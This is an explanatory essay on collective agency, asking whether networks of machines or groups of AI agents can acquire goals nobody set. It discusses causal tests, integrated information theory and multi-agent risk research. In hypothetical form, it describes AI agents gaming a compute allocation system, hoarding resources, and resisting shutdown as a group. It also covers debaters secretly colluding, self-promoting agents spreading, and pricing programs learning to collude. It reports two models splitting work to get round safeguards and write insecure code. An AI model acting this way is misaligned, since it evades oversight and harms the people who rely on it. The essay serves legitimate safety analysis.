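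List and Pettit agree that an agent needs such a web, but they say some groups have one, because a group facing the discursive dilemma has to keep its answers to many connected questions consistent. Bratman wonders whether only individual people need the web, and institutions are agents of a different kind. He leaves open whether anyone can successfully defend this view. It would at least fit the mound-building termite colony, which no one thinks has opinions about anything besides its mound.

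Bratman finds odd results in Ludwig's account too. Ludwig proposes that the members of a corporation are its shareholders, which implies that a manager without shares isn't among the people who act when the corporation acts. Membership also requires sharing an intention with others that the institution should work. A judge who turns up only for her salary would therefore not be a member of the state whose laws she applies. Bratman suggests she could count as a member if people who do have the shared intention set up the incentives she responds to.

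His more important reply is that something can be explained by its parts and still exist. Many philosophers explain a person's action as a process in which beliefs and desires cause the body to move, without concluding that nobody acts. In the same way, a company's action may consist of what its members think and do.

The individualists are right that a network does nothing unless its members do something, but it doesn't follow that at least one member must share the network's goal. To show that a network can have a goal none of its members has, someone would have to produce a system that literally pursues an outcome none of its parts is trying to bring about.

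### A causal test for groups

Jørgensen and colleagues propose checking whether a group is a collective agent by comparing a detailed model of its members with a simpler model in which the group is one agent with one goal. If the simpler model makes correct predictions, including about what would happen if somebody changed the situation, the group qualifies.

The detailed model has two layers. One contains the things that happen, such as actions, results and payoffs. The other contains the mechanism behind each of them, such as the policy by which a member chooses its actions or the odds that an action succeeds. Because the layers are separate, researchers can change a mechanism, for instance by lowering an action's payoff, and see whether the members change their policies in response. In the main version of the theory, a member is an agent with a given goal if, whatever the other mechanisms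 are, it adopts a policy that best serves that goal under them. Game theorists call such a policy a best response.

Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent non-trivial only if its policy differs between at least two situations. This condition is meant to exclude things that count as agents only because they could be indifferent between all outcomes.

The next step is to build the simpler model and say how it corresponds to the detailed one. The researchers need one translation for what happens and another for changes that somebody makes to the mechanisms. The two models must then agree:

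P(τ(V) after change y) = P(V\* after change ω(y))

Here V is everything that happens in the detailed model and τ(V) is a summary of it. V\* is what happens in the simpler model, and ω(y) is the translation of the change y. The equation has to hold for every change that has a translation and when nobody changes anything.

Suppose the price of flour doubles. A detailed model of a bakery chain might represent every manager, baker and buyer and predict the new price of a loaf. The simpler model treats the chain as a single profit-seeker whose costs have gone up. If both models make the same predictions about the price of a loaf, rent, wages and everything else that the translation between them covers, the chain behaves as one agent.

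Changing the situation matters because many groups look united until something changes. Commuters who arrive at a station every morning could be modeled as a single agent whose goal is to reach the station. If half their employers moved to another town, the commuters would split up, and the model would no longer predict their behavior.

An individualist can accept this procedure, since the simpler model has to agree with a model made up entirely of members. The simpler model's advantages are practical. The detailed model may take too much computation, or nobody may be able to look inside it to try out new changes. It may also be easier to ask how one country would react to another's policy than to trace the effect through every citizen. The test therefore supports a weaker claim than List's, because it can show that describing a group as an agent is accurate and useful, but not that we need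 the description.

### A goal that neither part has

The clearest example in the paper is actor-critic, a common design for programs that learn from rewards. The actor chooses an action, and the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. The critic's only aim is to predict accurately, so it succeeds equally well by correctly predicting a bad result or a good one. The actor's only aim is to choose the action with the highest prediction, so it can succeed even if the critic's predictions are too high.

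Suppose the actor can press a left or a right button, and each may open a door. (These numbers are invented.) The chance of a reward is 0.9 if the door opens and 0.2 if it stays shut. The left button opens it 30% of the time and the right button 60% of the time. An accurate critic will predict:

Left: 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41

Right: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62

The actor presses the right button. If someone rewires that button to open the door only 10% of the time, the critic's prediction for it falls to 0.27, and the actor switches to the left button. A single agent whose goal was to maximise reward would also have pressed the right button before the rewiring and the left button after it. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, in their one-step version, the system's choices match such an agent's whatever the odds. The whole system maximises reward, although neither the actor nor the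 critic has reward as its goal.

Checking the parts one at a time could therefore give a false sense of security. A standard method for identifying a single agent's incentives suggests that neither the actor nor the critic has an incentive to influence the door. The system as a whole does have one, because opening the door brings rewards. Kenton and colleagues had already suggested that the pair could be modelled as one agent, but hadn't explained why this was legitimate.

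The example counters the claim that a group's goal is always a goal of its members. It doesn't show that such goals appear by accident, since engineers combined the actor and the critic so that the system would get reward. The proof also assumes that the critic predicts perfectly and that the actor always follows the best prediction. The simpler model leaves the critic out, so we can't use it to work out what would happen if somebody tampered with the critic's predictions.

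### Why a common goal may not be enough

Jørgensen and colleagues give a small example in which two agents have the same goal but don't easily pass as one agent. Each agent chooses 0 or 1, and both always receive the same payoff, which is 2 if both choose 1, 1 if both choose 0, and nothing if they choose differently.

Suppose two programs have to use the same file format, and a new format is better than the old one. A model that treats the programs as a single agent predicts that they will always use the new format. But if both are using the old one, neither can gain by switching alone, because they could no longer read each other's files. They can stay with the old format even though both would work better with the new one, so the one-agent model fails the test.

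The result changes if each program chooses on the assumption that the other will adapt to its choice. Both then pick the new format, and together they count as one agent. So whether a group is a collective agent can depend on how its members reason about one another as well as on their goals. Jørgensen and colleagues say this could be particularly relevant to AI agents, which may deal with copies of themselves or be able to inspect each other's internal settings, but they leave the details for later work.

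### Five countries voting on pollution

The framework can also measure how close a group comes to being an agent. To illustrate this, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated 1,000 citizens in five countries, with between 99 and 412 citizens in each. Every country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's satisfaction is

U = aq − bq² − dQ²

where q is the citizen's own country's pollution and Q is the world's total. Pollution brings a benefit, a, that eventually runs into the cost b, and everyone suffers from the world's total according to d. The values of a, b and d differ from citizen to citizen.

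The researchers then made pollution less attractive by lowering *a* by different amounts for different citizens, as a tax or a campaign might. They calculated how much each country would pollute once every country had settled on a response to the others. Then they tried to predict the same amounts with a simpler model in which each country is one agent with its own version of the formula. They trained a neural network on 1,000 examples to convert changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in the countries' preferences, and tested it on 500 new ones.

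The countries used three voting rules in separate runs. Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, citizens report their preferences, payments give them a reason to be honest, and the country chooses the level that maximizes its citizens' total satisfaction. Under median voting, the country takes the middle vote. Under the last rule, a randomly chosen citizen decides. The table gives the average size of the error, added up over the five countries. The baseline always predicts that pollution will be the same as it was before the citizens' preferences changed.

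| Voting rule | Baseline error | Error with countries as agents | Compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95.0% smaller |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | 88.6% smaller |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | 9.3% larger |

The citizens were the same in every run, so the differences come from the rule that connects them. Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, adding up the citizens' formulas gives another formula of the same form, so each country behaves exactly like one agent. The remaining error of 0.062 comes from the neural network's imperfect learning. That error is a useful baseline for median voting, whose error is a little over twice as large.

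Under a random dictator, treating countries as agents gave larger errors than assuming that nothing had changed. The country has a coherent goal on any one draw, because the dictator has one, but the next dictator drawn may want something else. Much of the error comes from the unpredictability of the draw, which also makes the baseline error large. The model had these errors even though the researchers had supplied one of the quantities that it had to estimate under the other rules.

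The low error for median voting is weaker evidence of agency than it looks. In the simpler model, a country's pollution is q = α/2 − δQ, where α reflects how much the country likes pollution and δ how strongly it reacts to the world's total, Q. The neural network receives the changes for all 1,000 citizens and can output any α, so it could reproduce any level of pollution by setting α = 2(q + δQ). A flexible enough network could therefore match any voting rule that isn't random, even an irrational one. A better test would leave one country's citizens alone, change everyone else's preferences, and check whether that country adjusts as an agent with fixed preferences would. Jørgensen and colleagues use runs like this to estimate δ, but they don't report separately how well the model predicts them.

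They present the simulation as a proof of concept and say that they chose simplicity over realism. But it shows how a researcher could quantify collective agency, which most earlier discussion could only treat as present or absent.

### When a group cannot be an agent

It would be useful to know in advance that a network can't become an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues prove a first result of this kind, called Proposition 16. In plain words, if the parts of a group never change their policies, then the group as a whole isn't a non-trivial agent. The result needs these assumptions:

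- The simpler model agrees with the detailed one, and every change to a mechanism in the simpler model corresponds to some change in the detailed one.
- The summary keeps all the information about whatever the group's decision directly depends on.
- Each part that contributes to the decision has a fixed policy, whatever happens to the other mechanisms.

The proof compares any two situations in the simpler model. Each corresponds to a situation in the detailed model, and the parts follow the same policies in both. Because the summary keeps everything the decision depends on, the group's policy must also be the same in both. A non-trivial agent has to change its policy in some situation, so the group is not a non-trivial agent.

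A machine with a fixed policy can still act differently in different situations. A thermostat turns the heating on and off by a rule that never changes. The three machines that vote on requests also follow fixed rules. They may block one request and allow the next, but the consequences won't change how they decide, and voting together can't make them an agent.

The assumption about the summary is easy to overlook, but a careless summary can make a group of fixed parts look as if it were adapting. Suppose a filter blocks every request from one foreign internet provider and allows all others, and an observer records only whether each request came from abroad and whether it was blocked. If that provider's share of foreign traffic grows, the filter will block a larger proportion of foreign requests. The observer may think the filter has become stricter towards foreigners, although its rule hasn't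 changed.

How much the proposition rules out for AI agents depends on how they are modeled. An agent can respond to a failed attempt even though its language model's settings stay fixed. If the failure counts as another input to a fixed policy, the proposition's assumption of fixed policies holds. If the response counts as a change of policy, the assumption fails and the proposition doesn't apply. A similar choice arises with engineers who keep rewriting a network's rules, because including them in the model adds parts that adapt.

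The converse of the proposition doesn't hold either. The two programs stuck with the old file format would each switch if the other did, so they adapt, but they don't act as one agent.

### What the framework has not yet been tried on

Jørgensen and colleagues haven't applied the framework to groups of language-model agents, or to several programs that learn from rewards in a shared environment. They discuss both in an appendix as possible next steps. They also have no general theory of when collective agents will appear, and they leave inferring a group's goal from its behaviour to future work.

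The method is easiest to use on groups that have settled, where every member has already responded to all the others. Its models don't naturally cover the learning that leads there, and programs that learn at the same time may never settle. In rock-paper-scissors, one program might learn to favour paper, so its opponent learns to favour scissors, which pushes the first towards rock, and so on. A group of AI agents that keep revising their plans could behave more like these programs than like the five countries.

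One use Jørgensen and colleagues suggest is checking AI debate, a safety proposal in which AI systems argue against each other so that people can judge which is right. Debate works only if the debaters really are opponents. If they secretly cooperated, they could form a collective agent with a goal other than helping people find the truth. A result like Proposition 16 might one day rule out such an agent.

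Unlike the simulation's citizens, most groups of AI agents have no known formula for what each member wants. An investigator could still run a rough version of the test by changing what the group's actions achieve and comparing two sets of predictions, one based on a single group goal and one on the members' separate assignments. That requires rerunning the group under new conditions, which is simple enough in a laboratory but harder after an incident like the one in July 2026.

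## Whether size and connection alone could produce goals

The actor and the critic started with goals, and engineers chose how to connect them. According to the old prediction, a network will wake up if it has enough simple machines with enough connections, as in a brain, even if no machine starts with a goal and no engineer chooses how to connect them.

### Who belongs to the network

Arthur C. Clarke's 1960s short story "Dial F for Frankenstein" is about a telephone network. As its links multiply, the network starts to behave like a newborn baby and causes global chaos by taking over financial, transport and military systems, according to a summary by the journalist John Markoff, quoted in History of Information's *Arthur C. Clarke Publishes "Dial F for Frankenstein"*. The mind in the story consists of telephone equipment, not the people who build the network and suffer from it.

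Later writers usually counted people as part of the network. Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) listed four ways in which technology might produce greater than human intelligence. One was that large computer networks "(and their associated users)" might wake up. Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, thought the internet was the fastest-moving example of people and machines working as one tool. He suspected that the computer systems of the day would have collapsed under their own complexity without the advice that administrators gave one another on Usenet, an early discussion system. He also wrote that if there were networked chips in everything, it might *seem* as if all our artefacts had suddenly woken, but he didn't describe how that would happen.

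In the same year Gregory Stock published *Metaman*, which describes humanity and its technology as a "superorganism" with people as its cells, libraries as its memory, transport as its nervous system and the mass media as its consciousness. Francis Heylighen and his colleagues in Brussels have developed a similar idea, the global brain, in which the internet joins people and their machines into a single information-processing system that nobody commands. They compare web pages to nerve cells and links to the connections between those cells, and they expect the result to leave people freer. In 1996 Heylighen and Johan Bollen proposed algorithms to make the web collectively intelligent, which would have been unnecessary if growth alone could make it so.

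A network that includes people already contains billions of parts that have goals, learn, remember and change their minds. It could still be hard to say whether the whole network has a goal of its own, as it is with companies and courts, but nobody has to explain how goals got into it. Only a network without people, like Clarke's, would test whether connection alone can produce goals.

### The argument from the brain

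The argument for Clarke's version can be put in three steps:

1. A brain has a mind because it has a huge number of simple parts with a huge number of connections between them.
2. A computer network can have as many parts and connections.
3. So a computer network can have a mind.

The neuroscientist Christof Koch defended a similar idea, that size and connection could produce consciousness, in Slate's *Could the Internet Ever "Wake Up"?* (2012). He said that one of his nerve cells feels nothing, but 100 billion of them together can feel pain and see blue. In the same way, each computer feels nothing, but it might already "feel like something" to be the internet.

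Even if the internet were conscious, it would not necessarily have goals. Koch said that a conscious internet might have none of our survival instincts, because it didn't evolve by fighting to stay alive. He thought that a large power failure might hurt it, but something can feel pain without being able to do anything about it.

### Counting the parts

Koch supported the second premise with a rough calculation. He multiplied several billion computers by the hundreds of millions of transistors (tiny electronic switches) in each and got about 10¹⁸ transistors. That is about a thousand times the number of synapses in the brain, which has about 10¹⁵ of these junctions through which nerve cells signal to one another. The multiplication is correct, and the total would be much higher today because chips have far more transistors.

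The comparison is odd, though, because a transistor is a part and a synapse is a connection between parts. If we instead count each computer as one nerve cell, the brain had more parts in 2012, with 86 billion cells to several billion computers. Its lead in connections was even larger, since a nerve cell has about a thousand on average, while a laptop usually reaches the internet through a single cable or radio link. Nearly all of Koch's transistors are connected only to others in the same machine.

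The figures are also uncertain. The neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski, writing in Edge's *What Is Your Dangerous Idea?* (2006), assumed that each synapse stores about one byte and put the brain's storage at 10¹⁵ bits, roughly the amount of data then on the internet. At eight bits to the byte, that implies about 10¹⁴ synapses, a tenth of Koch's number. Researchers agree even less about how much computing a single nerve cell does. Vinge reported that some participants at a 1992 workshop thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power, while others cited work suggesting the gap might be as large as a factor of ten billion.

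Sejnowski expected the internet's raw storage and communications capacity to overtake the brain's by 2015. His estimate of the brain's storage capacity was 10¹⁵ bits, or 125 terabytes. Nobody expects a handful of large hard drives to develop goals, though they can now hold that much data.

Brains are the best evidence that the number of parts isn't what matters. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, point out that the cerebellum has 69 billion of our 86 billion nerve cells but apparently has little to do with consciousness. People who lose most of it to a stroke slur their speech and walk unsteadily, but don't report being less conscious. A bee has about 800,000 nerve cells, one for every 100,000 of ours. It can learn its way through a maze, and if the flowers in one field are gone it will look in another, so it has goals in the ordinary sense. Its cells form feedback circuits up to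 ten times as dense as those in our cerebral cortex, which suggests the pattern of connections matters a good deal.

### What shaped the connections

The first premise leaves out where a brain's connections came from. Daniel Dennett and the physicist Sean Carroll, whom Slate also interviewed, objected on these grounds. Dennett agreed that the internet was the right kind of stuff to be the physical basis of a planetary mind. But brain connections serve specific purposes, and he thought it very unlikely that a network built for other purposes would share the necessary design. Natural selection shaped brains over millions of generations, and Carroll saw nothing that would similarly push the internet towards consciousness.

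Both were talking about consciousness, but the objection applies at least as well to goals. Animals whose wiring led them to food left more descendants than those whose wiring didn't. Learning does something similar within one lifetime. When a rat presses a lever and food arrives, connections in its brain change, making it more likely to press the lever again. In both cases the outcome of an action affects which connections survive, so the wiring ends up organised around getting that outcome.

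Language models provide something close to a controlled experiment, because a model has the same number of parts and connections before and after training. Koch (2019), in *Proust among the Machines*, described a model with more than a billion connections that was trained on eight million web pages to predict the next word. Before training, the model produces gibberish. Training improves its predictions by changing the strengths of its connections, using a measure of how wrong the last prediction was.

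Internet routers, by contrast, select routes using rules that engineers wrote and preferences that each router's owner set. A packet typically crosses six to ten links, according to Explain that Stuff's *The Internet and the brain*, and each router announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach. If a cable breaks, the neighbours withdraw the route and packets go another way. This rerouting looks purposeful, but it depends on the announcements, not on whether packets arrive. If a faulty router keeps announcing a route while discarding every packet, its neighbours will keep sending packets to it until a customer complains and a person fixes it.

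Sejnowski has argued that the internet is more like an organism than this suggests. He writes that it regulates itself, finds the best routes as it goes, and has grown far beyond what its inventors imagined, in a way that resembles evolution more than engineering. This is partly right, since nobody planned the internet as a whole and technologies that worked badly have died out. But natural selection needs a population in which some members leave more copies than others, and there is only one internet. The novelist Robert J. Sawyer, who wrote a trilogy about the web becoming conscious, told Slate that a conscious internet would have an unusual psychology because it would have no rivals. The lack of rivals is also a reason to doubt that it would have acquired a psychology at all. Selection has acted on the internet's parts, favouring those that engineers and customers found useful.

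### Integrated information theory

Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory makes connection central to consciousness. It holds that a system is conscious to the extent that, as a whole, it affects its own future in ways that its separate parts don't. Koch, who has worked on the theory with Tononi, writes in Communications of the ACM that nerve cells that make other nerve cells fire are one example of such a system.

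Two lamps that update once a second can illustrate integrated information, though the real measure is much more complicated. In one arrangement, each lamp stays as it was. Cutting the wire between them changes nothing, so they are just two separate lamps, with 0 bits of integrated information. In another arrangement, each lamp copies what the other was doing a second ago. Anyone who knows the state of both can predict the next state exactly, which amounts to 2 bits of information if all four combinations of on and off are equally common. After the wire is cut, knowing a lamp's own state doesn't help predict what either lamp will do next. Both bits are lost, so this pair has 2 bits of integrated information.

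The full theory calculates a quantity called Φ (phi) by comparing the intact system with versions of it cut in every possible way. If some cut makes no difference, the system isn't a single mind. Two people in conversation would pass this test, because they affect each other. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) explains that the theory therefore also requires a mind to integrate more information than any of its subsystems and any larger system it belongs to. Each person's brain is far more integrated than the conversation, so the two people are separate minds and don't form a third one together.

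Under this rule, the internet would be conscious only if it were more integrated than every person or machine inside it, which looks unlikely. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) argues that even one computer would probably break down into many small parts with negligible causal structure, whatever software it ran. Tononi and Koch likewise conclude that digital computers would experience "next to nothing", even if they faithfully simulated a human brain, and that a group of individuals isn't conscious either. Koch's remarks to Slate two years earlier are hard to reconcile with this. Nautilus' *What Counts as Consciousness* describes his conscious internet as distinctly speculative.

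Nobody can check this by calculating Φ for the internet. According to *Improved Measures of Integrated Information* (2016), the computation required grows super-exponentially with the information in the system. A system of n parts can be split in two in 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways, which is 511 for ten parts and more than the number of atoms in the observable universe for 300.

Even a reliable value of Φ wouldn't tell us whether the internet has goals. The lamps that copy each other score above zero, and Tononi accepts that even a photodiode could have a tiny amount of consciousness. But the lamps aren't trying to do anything, and would copy each other whatever was happening around them. Conversely, an AI agent that tries one route after another to finish a task is pursuing an outcome, although the theory implies that the computer running it feels next to nothing. As *Agency in Artificial Intelligence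 Systems* (2025) explains, the theory is about experience, not about what a system does. Someone who accepts it therefore has little reason to worry that the internet is suffering, but can't use it to judge whether the internet is dangerous.

### The argument that the United States is conscious

Other theories of consciousness more readily allow that a large group could be conscious. In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, the philosopher Schwitzgebel (2014) starts from materialism, the view that we are conscious because of how the matter in us is organised. Most materialists think rabbits are conscious, and they would presumably say the same of intelligent aliens with very different bodies. Schwitzgebel imagines two kinds. One has a brain spread through a thousand detachable tentacles that communicate by light. The other looks like a woolly mammoth but has ten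 million insects in its head and hump instead of nerve cells. He argues that if scattered parts and insect parts don't prevent consciousness, it's hard to see why a country couldn't be conscious too.

He compares the number of connections in a brain with the amount of information people in the United States take in from one another. A brain has about 10¹¹ nerve cells with a thousand connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections in total. The United States has about 3 × 10⁸ people, and each eye has about 10⁸ light-sensitive cells. If 1/300 of what one eye takes in counts as information from other people, the total for the country is also 10¹⁴.

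Schwitzgebel says that a vast download, even at 10¹⁷ bits per second, presumably wouldn't be conscious, because the information also has to serve "coordinated, goal-directed responsiveness". He thinks the United States meets this condition because its army goes around a mountain instead of crashing into it, its government responds to attacks, and its census counts its own people. He is therefore using the country's goals as evidence that it is conscious. His argument can't show that a network will acquire goals, because it assumes that the system already has them.

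The philosopher David Chalmers suggested a reply, without endorsing it. Perhaps the country's abilities come mostly from the abilities of its people and only a little from the way they are connected. A mammoth with two tiny people in its hump, who talk to each other and work the controls, doesn't seem to have a third mind. Schwitzgebel answers that the United States has hundreds of millions of people exchanging huge amounts of information, and that much of the work in our own brains happens inside subsystems that then share their results. That answer may save the argument that the country is conscious. But if Chalmers's suggestion is right about where the abilities come from, it weakens the case for a mind in a network of telephone exchanges, which have very little ability to contribute.

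Tononi's rule that a mind can't contain, or be part of, another mind would also exclude the United States from having a mind. Schwitzgebel objects that, under this rule, if an election became large and complicated enough to integrate more information than a human brain, all the voters would lose consciousness without behaving any differently. A single postal ballot might be enough to cause this.

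François Kammerer defended a narrower rule in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (2015). Roughly, if a group seems conscious only because its members consciously think about the group, the group isn't conscious. The rule doesn't exclude the mammoth, because its insects have no idea that they are part of one, but it may exclude the United States, because Americans do think about their country. Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, replies with the case of Leo, who handles the video feeds that let a conscious group "see" part of an ocean trench. One day Leo is so depressed that he keeps working only because he remembers that the group depends on him. Since his work that day requires a thought about the group, Kammerer's rule seems to imply that the group no longer consciously sees that part of the trench, even though the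 feeds haven't changed.

Dennett objects on more practical grounds that calling a country conscious is more misleading than false, because it invites people to imagine something too much like a human mind. Schwitzgebel agrees that we shouldn't assume a country's anger feels like ours. He is also unsure whether he has given a reason to believe the United States is conscious, challenged materialists to say what the country lacks, or given a reason to distrust grand theories of mind.

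### What has to be added to connection

In Horgan's *Christof Koch on Free Will*, Koch names the immune system as a biological network that doesn't give rise to experience. It is still quite good at pursuing an outcome. Some of its cells make antibodies of many different shapes. The cells whose antibodies stick to an invading virus multiply, with small variations, and those whose antibodies stick better multiply more. Some survive for years and can respond if the virus returns. If it returns in a different form, the same process can produce new antibodies that fit it. The cells do this without a central controller and without needing any understanding of what a virus is.

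The immune system has three things that a mere collection of connected parts lacks: feedback on outcomes, memory and adaptation. A cell's fate depends on whether its antibody worked. Memory keeps the system from treating every infection as new. The system adapts because the mix of cells changes according to what has worked. Adaptation is the hardest of the three to do without. Jørgensen and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, parts that never change their policies can't form an agent that changes its own.

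Today's networks have these features to very different degrees:

| Network | Feedback on outcomes | Memory | Parts that adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet routers | Almost none; they hear which routes are open | A table of current routes | No; people rewrite the rules |
| Congestion control | Missing packets, on each computer's own connections | The current sending rate | Speeds change, but the classic rules don't |
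| Recommendation system on a video site | What people click on and how long they watch | Records of past viewing | Yes, through retraining |
| Group of AI agents with shared files | The results of their own actions, and one another's reports | Files and messages, for as long as they last | Yes, within a task |

Routers are the part of the internet most like Clarke's telephone exchanges, but they have the fewest of the features needed to produce goals. Making the network ten times bigger would add more routers that don't track whether packets arrived. Feedback produces a goal only if something determines which results make a change worth keeping. In the immune system, natural selection did this long ago. The recommendation system has every feature in the table and steers quite effectively, but a company chose what it steers towards, usually by deciding which clicks count as success.

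Groups of AI agents are the most interesting case, because their members can adapt without waiting for an engineer and can learn from one another's results. But a group can have all three features without having a goal of its own. For example, two agents working for different people on the same document could each check their results, keep notes and change tactics when something failed, and still keep undoing each other's edits.

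## How interacting agents could come to pursue a goal nobody set

In the taxonomy of Hammond and colleagues, groups of AI agents can fail in three ways. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal get in each other's way. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate, for example when two agents keep undoing each other's edits. In collusion, agents cooperate although people wanted them to compete. Seven conditions make such failures more likely: agents know different things, small changes spread through a network, competition rewards bad behaviour, feedback loops run out of control, agents can't make promises that others trust, groups open up new kinds of attack, and agency emerges at the level of the group. Emergent agency matters most here, but competition and feedback also matter because it might arise through them.

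### New abilities and new goals

Hammond and colleagues divide emergent agency into emergent capabilities and emergent goals. A group has an emergent capability if it can do something that none of its members can do alone. For example, one program might plan research, another predict the properties of molecules, and a third work out how to make the molecules. Together they could design a dangerous chemical.

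In a test that Hammond and colleagues describe, individual language models succeeded less than 3% of the time when the task was to write code with security flaws. Claude 3 Opus, a capable model with strict safeguards, and Llama 2 70B, a weaker model whose safeguards someone had broken, succeeded 43% of the time when they divided up the work. Working together gave the models a new ability, but a person chose their goal and decided which model should do what.

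*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might first appear as a "patchwork" of limited agents, rather than as the single powerful system researchers often imagine. AGI here means AI that can do any task people routinely do. To write a financial report, one agent could send a second to find news and company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse the trends, then combine the results. With enough specialists, the group might be able to do almost any task.

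The reasons for expecting this are partly economic. A business has little reason to pay for the most powerful model if a cheap specialist can do the job. AI agents may also be easier to organise than people, since they can exchange information very quickly and may be copies of the same model. They might not need a central coordinator, because they could find one another in directories and borrow or buy the skills they lacked. Tomašev and colleagues warn that nobody may notice immediately when such a network reaches general intelligence. They suggest watching for groups that routinely solve problems across many fields that none of their members can solve alone.

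However, most of this argument concerns a network's capabilities rather than its goals. The four agents write a financial report because somebody wants one. A patchwork could become extremely capable and still do only what people asked, like a large company's computer system.

To illustrate an emergent goal, Hammond and colleagues imagine moderation bots that together shift users' politics, though each bot only raises engagement or filters content. The example doesn't show how the bots would come to work toward the same outcome. A group of agents might come to do so in at least five ways.

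### Pooling what every task needs

Agents with different tasks often need the same things. Suppose a university has one agent that schedules exams, another that translates lecture notes and another that sorts telescope images, all on the same overloaded computers. Each finds that it could finish sooner with more computing time. The exam agent discovers how to word a request so that the automatic allocation system approves it, and tells the others. They start making requests together after finding that this works even better. They then begin to reserve extra time in case one of them needs it later. The group is now trying to get more computing time than its tasks require, and nobody at the university asked it to.

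Hammond and colleagues suggest that a group of agents could benefit from seeking power or preserving itself even if no single member would. For instance, if an exam agent and a translator came to rely on each other's work, each would have a reason to keep the other running. The group would then resist a shutdown even though neither agent was trying to protect itself. This is a theoretical possibility, and they don't report having seen it.

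Agents may not pool their resources, because those that need the same thing have as much reason to compete for it as to share it. Which they do depends largely on whether they can all use it at once. Ten agents can use the same password at the same time, but not the same hour of computing time. Pooling is therefore more plausible for access and information than for money or computing power.

Even a successful pool might last only until the tasks ended or the university gave each agent its own computer.

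### Copying what succeeds

A goal can also spread through selection, as goals did in animals. Suppose a company sells many versions of an AI travel agent, and one version happens to remind customers how much money it has saved them. Customers renew that version slightly more often, so the company makes more copies of it and bases new versions on it. Eventually most of its agents promote themselves this way, although nobody at the company decided that they should.

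A small advantage is enough if it lasts. Say that 1% of the agents praise themselves at the start, and that this version gains 5% more copies per round than the rest. There is 1 self-praising agent for every 99 others, and the ratio between them grows by a factor of 1.05 each round. After n rounds it is

1.05ⁿ / 99

The self-praising agents become the majority when this ratio passes 1, which requires n > ln 99 / ln 1.05 ≈ 94.2, or 95 rounds. Their share grows slowly at first, reaching about 10% after 50 rounds, but it exceeds 99% after 189. Reaching a majority takes almost eight years if each round takes a month, but about four days if software makes the copies and each round takes an hour.

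The calculation holds the advantage constant, but it will often change. Hammond and colleagues point out that how well a behaviour works can depend on how common it is. An agent that books fashionable restaurants at one minute past midnight does very well until every other agent does the same. How fast a behaviour spreads also depends on how quickly users abandon unsuccessful agents and developers replace them.

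The least secure step here is inferring a goal from the spread of a trait. A trait can spread without anyone or anything aiming at it, just as pale mice become common on pale sand without any mouse trying to be pale. Selection produces a goal only if the successful trait is a way of pursuing something, for example if the agents that last longest are those that find new ways to stop customers from cancelling. Even then, each agent might have that goal separately. A group goal would be more likely if companies kept or dropped whole teams of agents according to how well each team did, because a team could then succeed through the way its members worked together.

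Selection by competition is central to AI researcher Critch's (2021) argument in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. A robust agent-agnostic process is one that tends to continue regardless of which agents carry out its steps. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one stops to look in a shop window, the others keep walking and he catches up. The people at the front choose the way, but different people may be at the front at different times. If you wanted to keep one friend away, it might be easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere.

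Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, says that in such cases we learn more from studying roles than individuals. To understand a market, for instance, it may help more to know whether it has a monopoly, a regulator or a union than to study what one firm might do.

Critch tells a story he calls the production web. Companies start using AI software to advise their managers, and the software works so well that it replaces many of the managers. Companies that automate less fall behind. The automated ones increasingly trade with one another in materials, construction, electricity and precision manufacturing, until they can operate without any outside company. They sell people plentiful, cheap goods, so it is hard to show in court that they are doing harm. By the time everyone realises that the companies are pursuing the wrong objectives, people depend on them too much to stop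 them, and the story ends with human extinction.

In a second version, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In a third, banks automate too and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with strict rules lose business and loosen them. The order of events changes but the result is the same, because companies that produce faster keep displacing slower ones. Critch compares this pressure to a control loop, like the one in a heating system that keeps correcting the temperature. If he is right, making each AI system behave well may not be enough, and people would also need to reduce the pressure to compete.

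The story is least convincing about what happens inside each company. An AI chief executive that faithfully served its shareholders would have no reason to use up the air they breathe. It could compete hard and still spend the profits on what they wanted. Perhaps boards afraid of losing to faster rivals would tell their systems to consult them less often, and small mistakes about what shareholders want would build up. But competition more easily explains why a company would produce as much as it could than why it would stop serving its shareholders.

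### Learning to keep prices high

Agents can also learn to work together because each one's results depend on what the others do. The best evidence comes from pricing software. Competing sellers would earn more between them if they all kept their prices high, but each normally has a reason to undercut the others and win their customers, who benefit from the lower prices.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested whether simple learning programs could overcome this temptation without exchanging messages. The programs used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of how much profit each price is likely to bring in the long run, given the prices that both sellers charged recently. After each round a program updates one entry in the table:

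new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate for the next round)

Here α is how quickly the program learns and δ is how much weight it gives future profit. As an invented example, suppose α is 0.1, δ is 0.9 and the old estimate is 100 for both keeping the price high and cutting it. If the program keeps its price high, it earns 12 now and its highest estimate for the next round is 110. The new estimate is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (12 + 0.9 × 110) = 101.1. If it cuts its price, it earns 15 now, but its rival responds with a lower price and the highest estimate for the next round is only 80. The new estimate is 98.7. The program gradually learns not to cut its price, even though doing so earns more in the current round.

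The programs consistently learned to charge well above the competitive level, though somewhat less than a monopoly would. When one cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a while, and then both gradually returned to high ones. Coordination weakened with three or four sellers but didn't disappear. Learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds.

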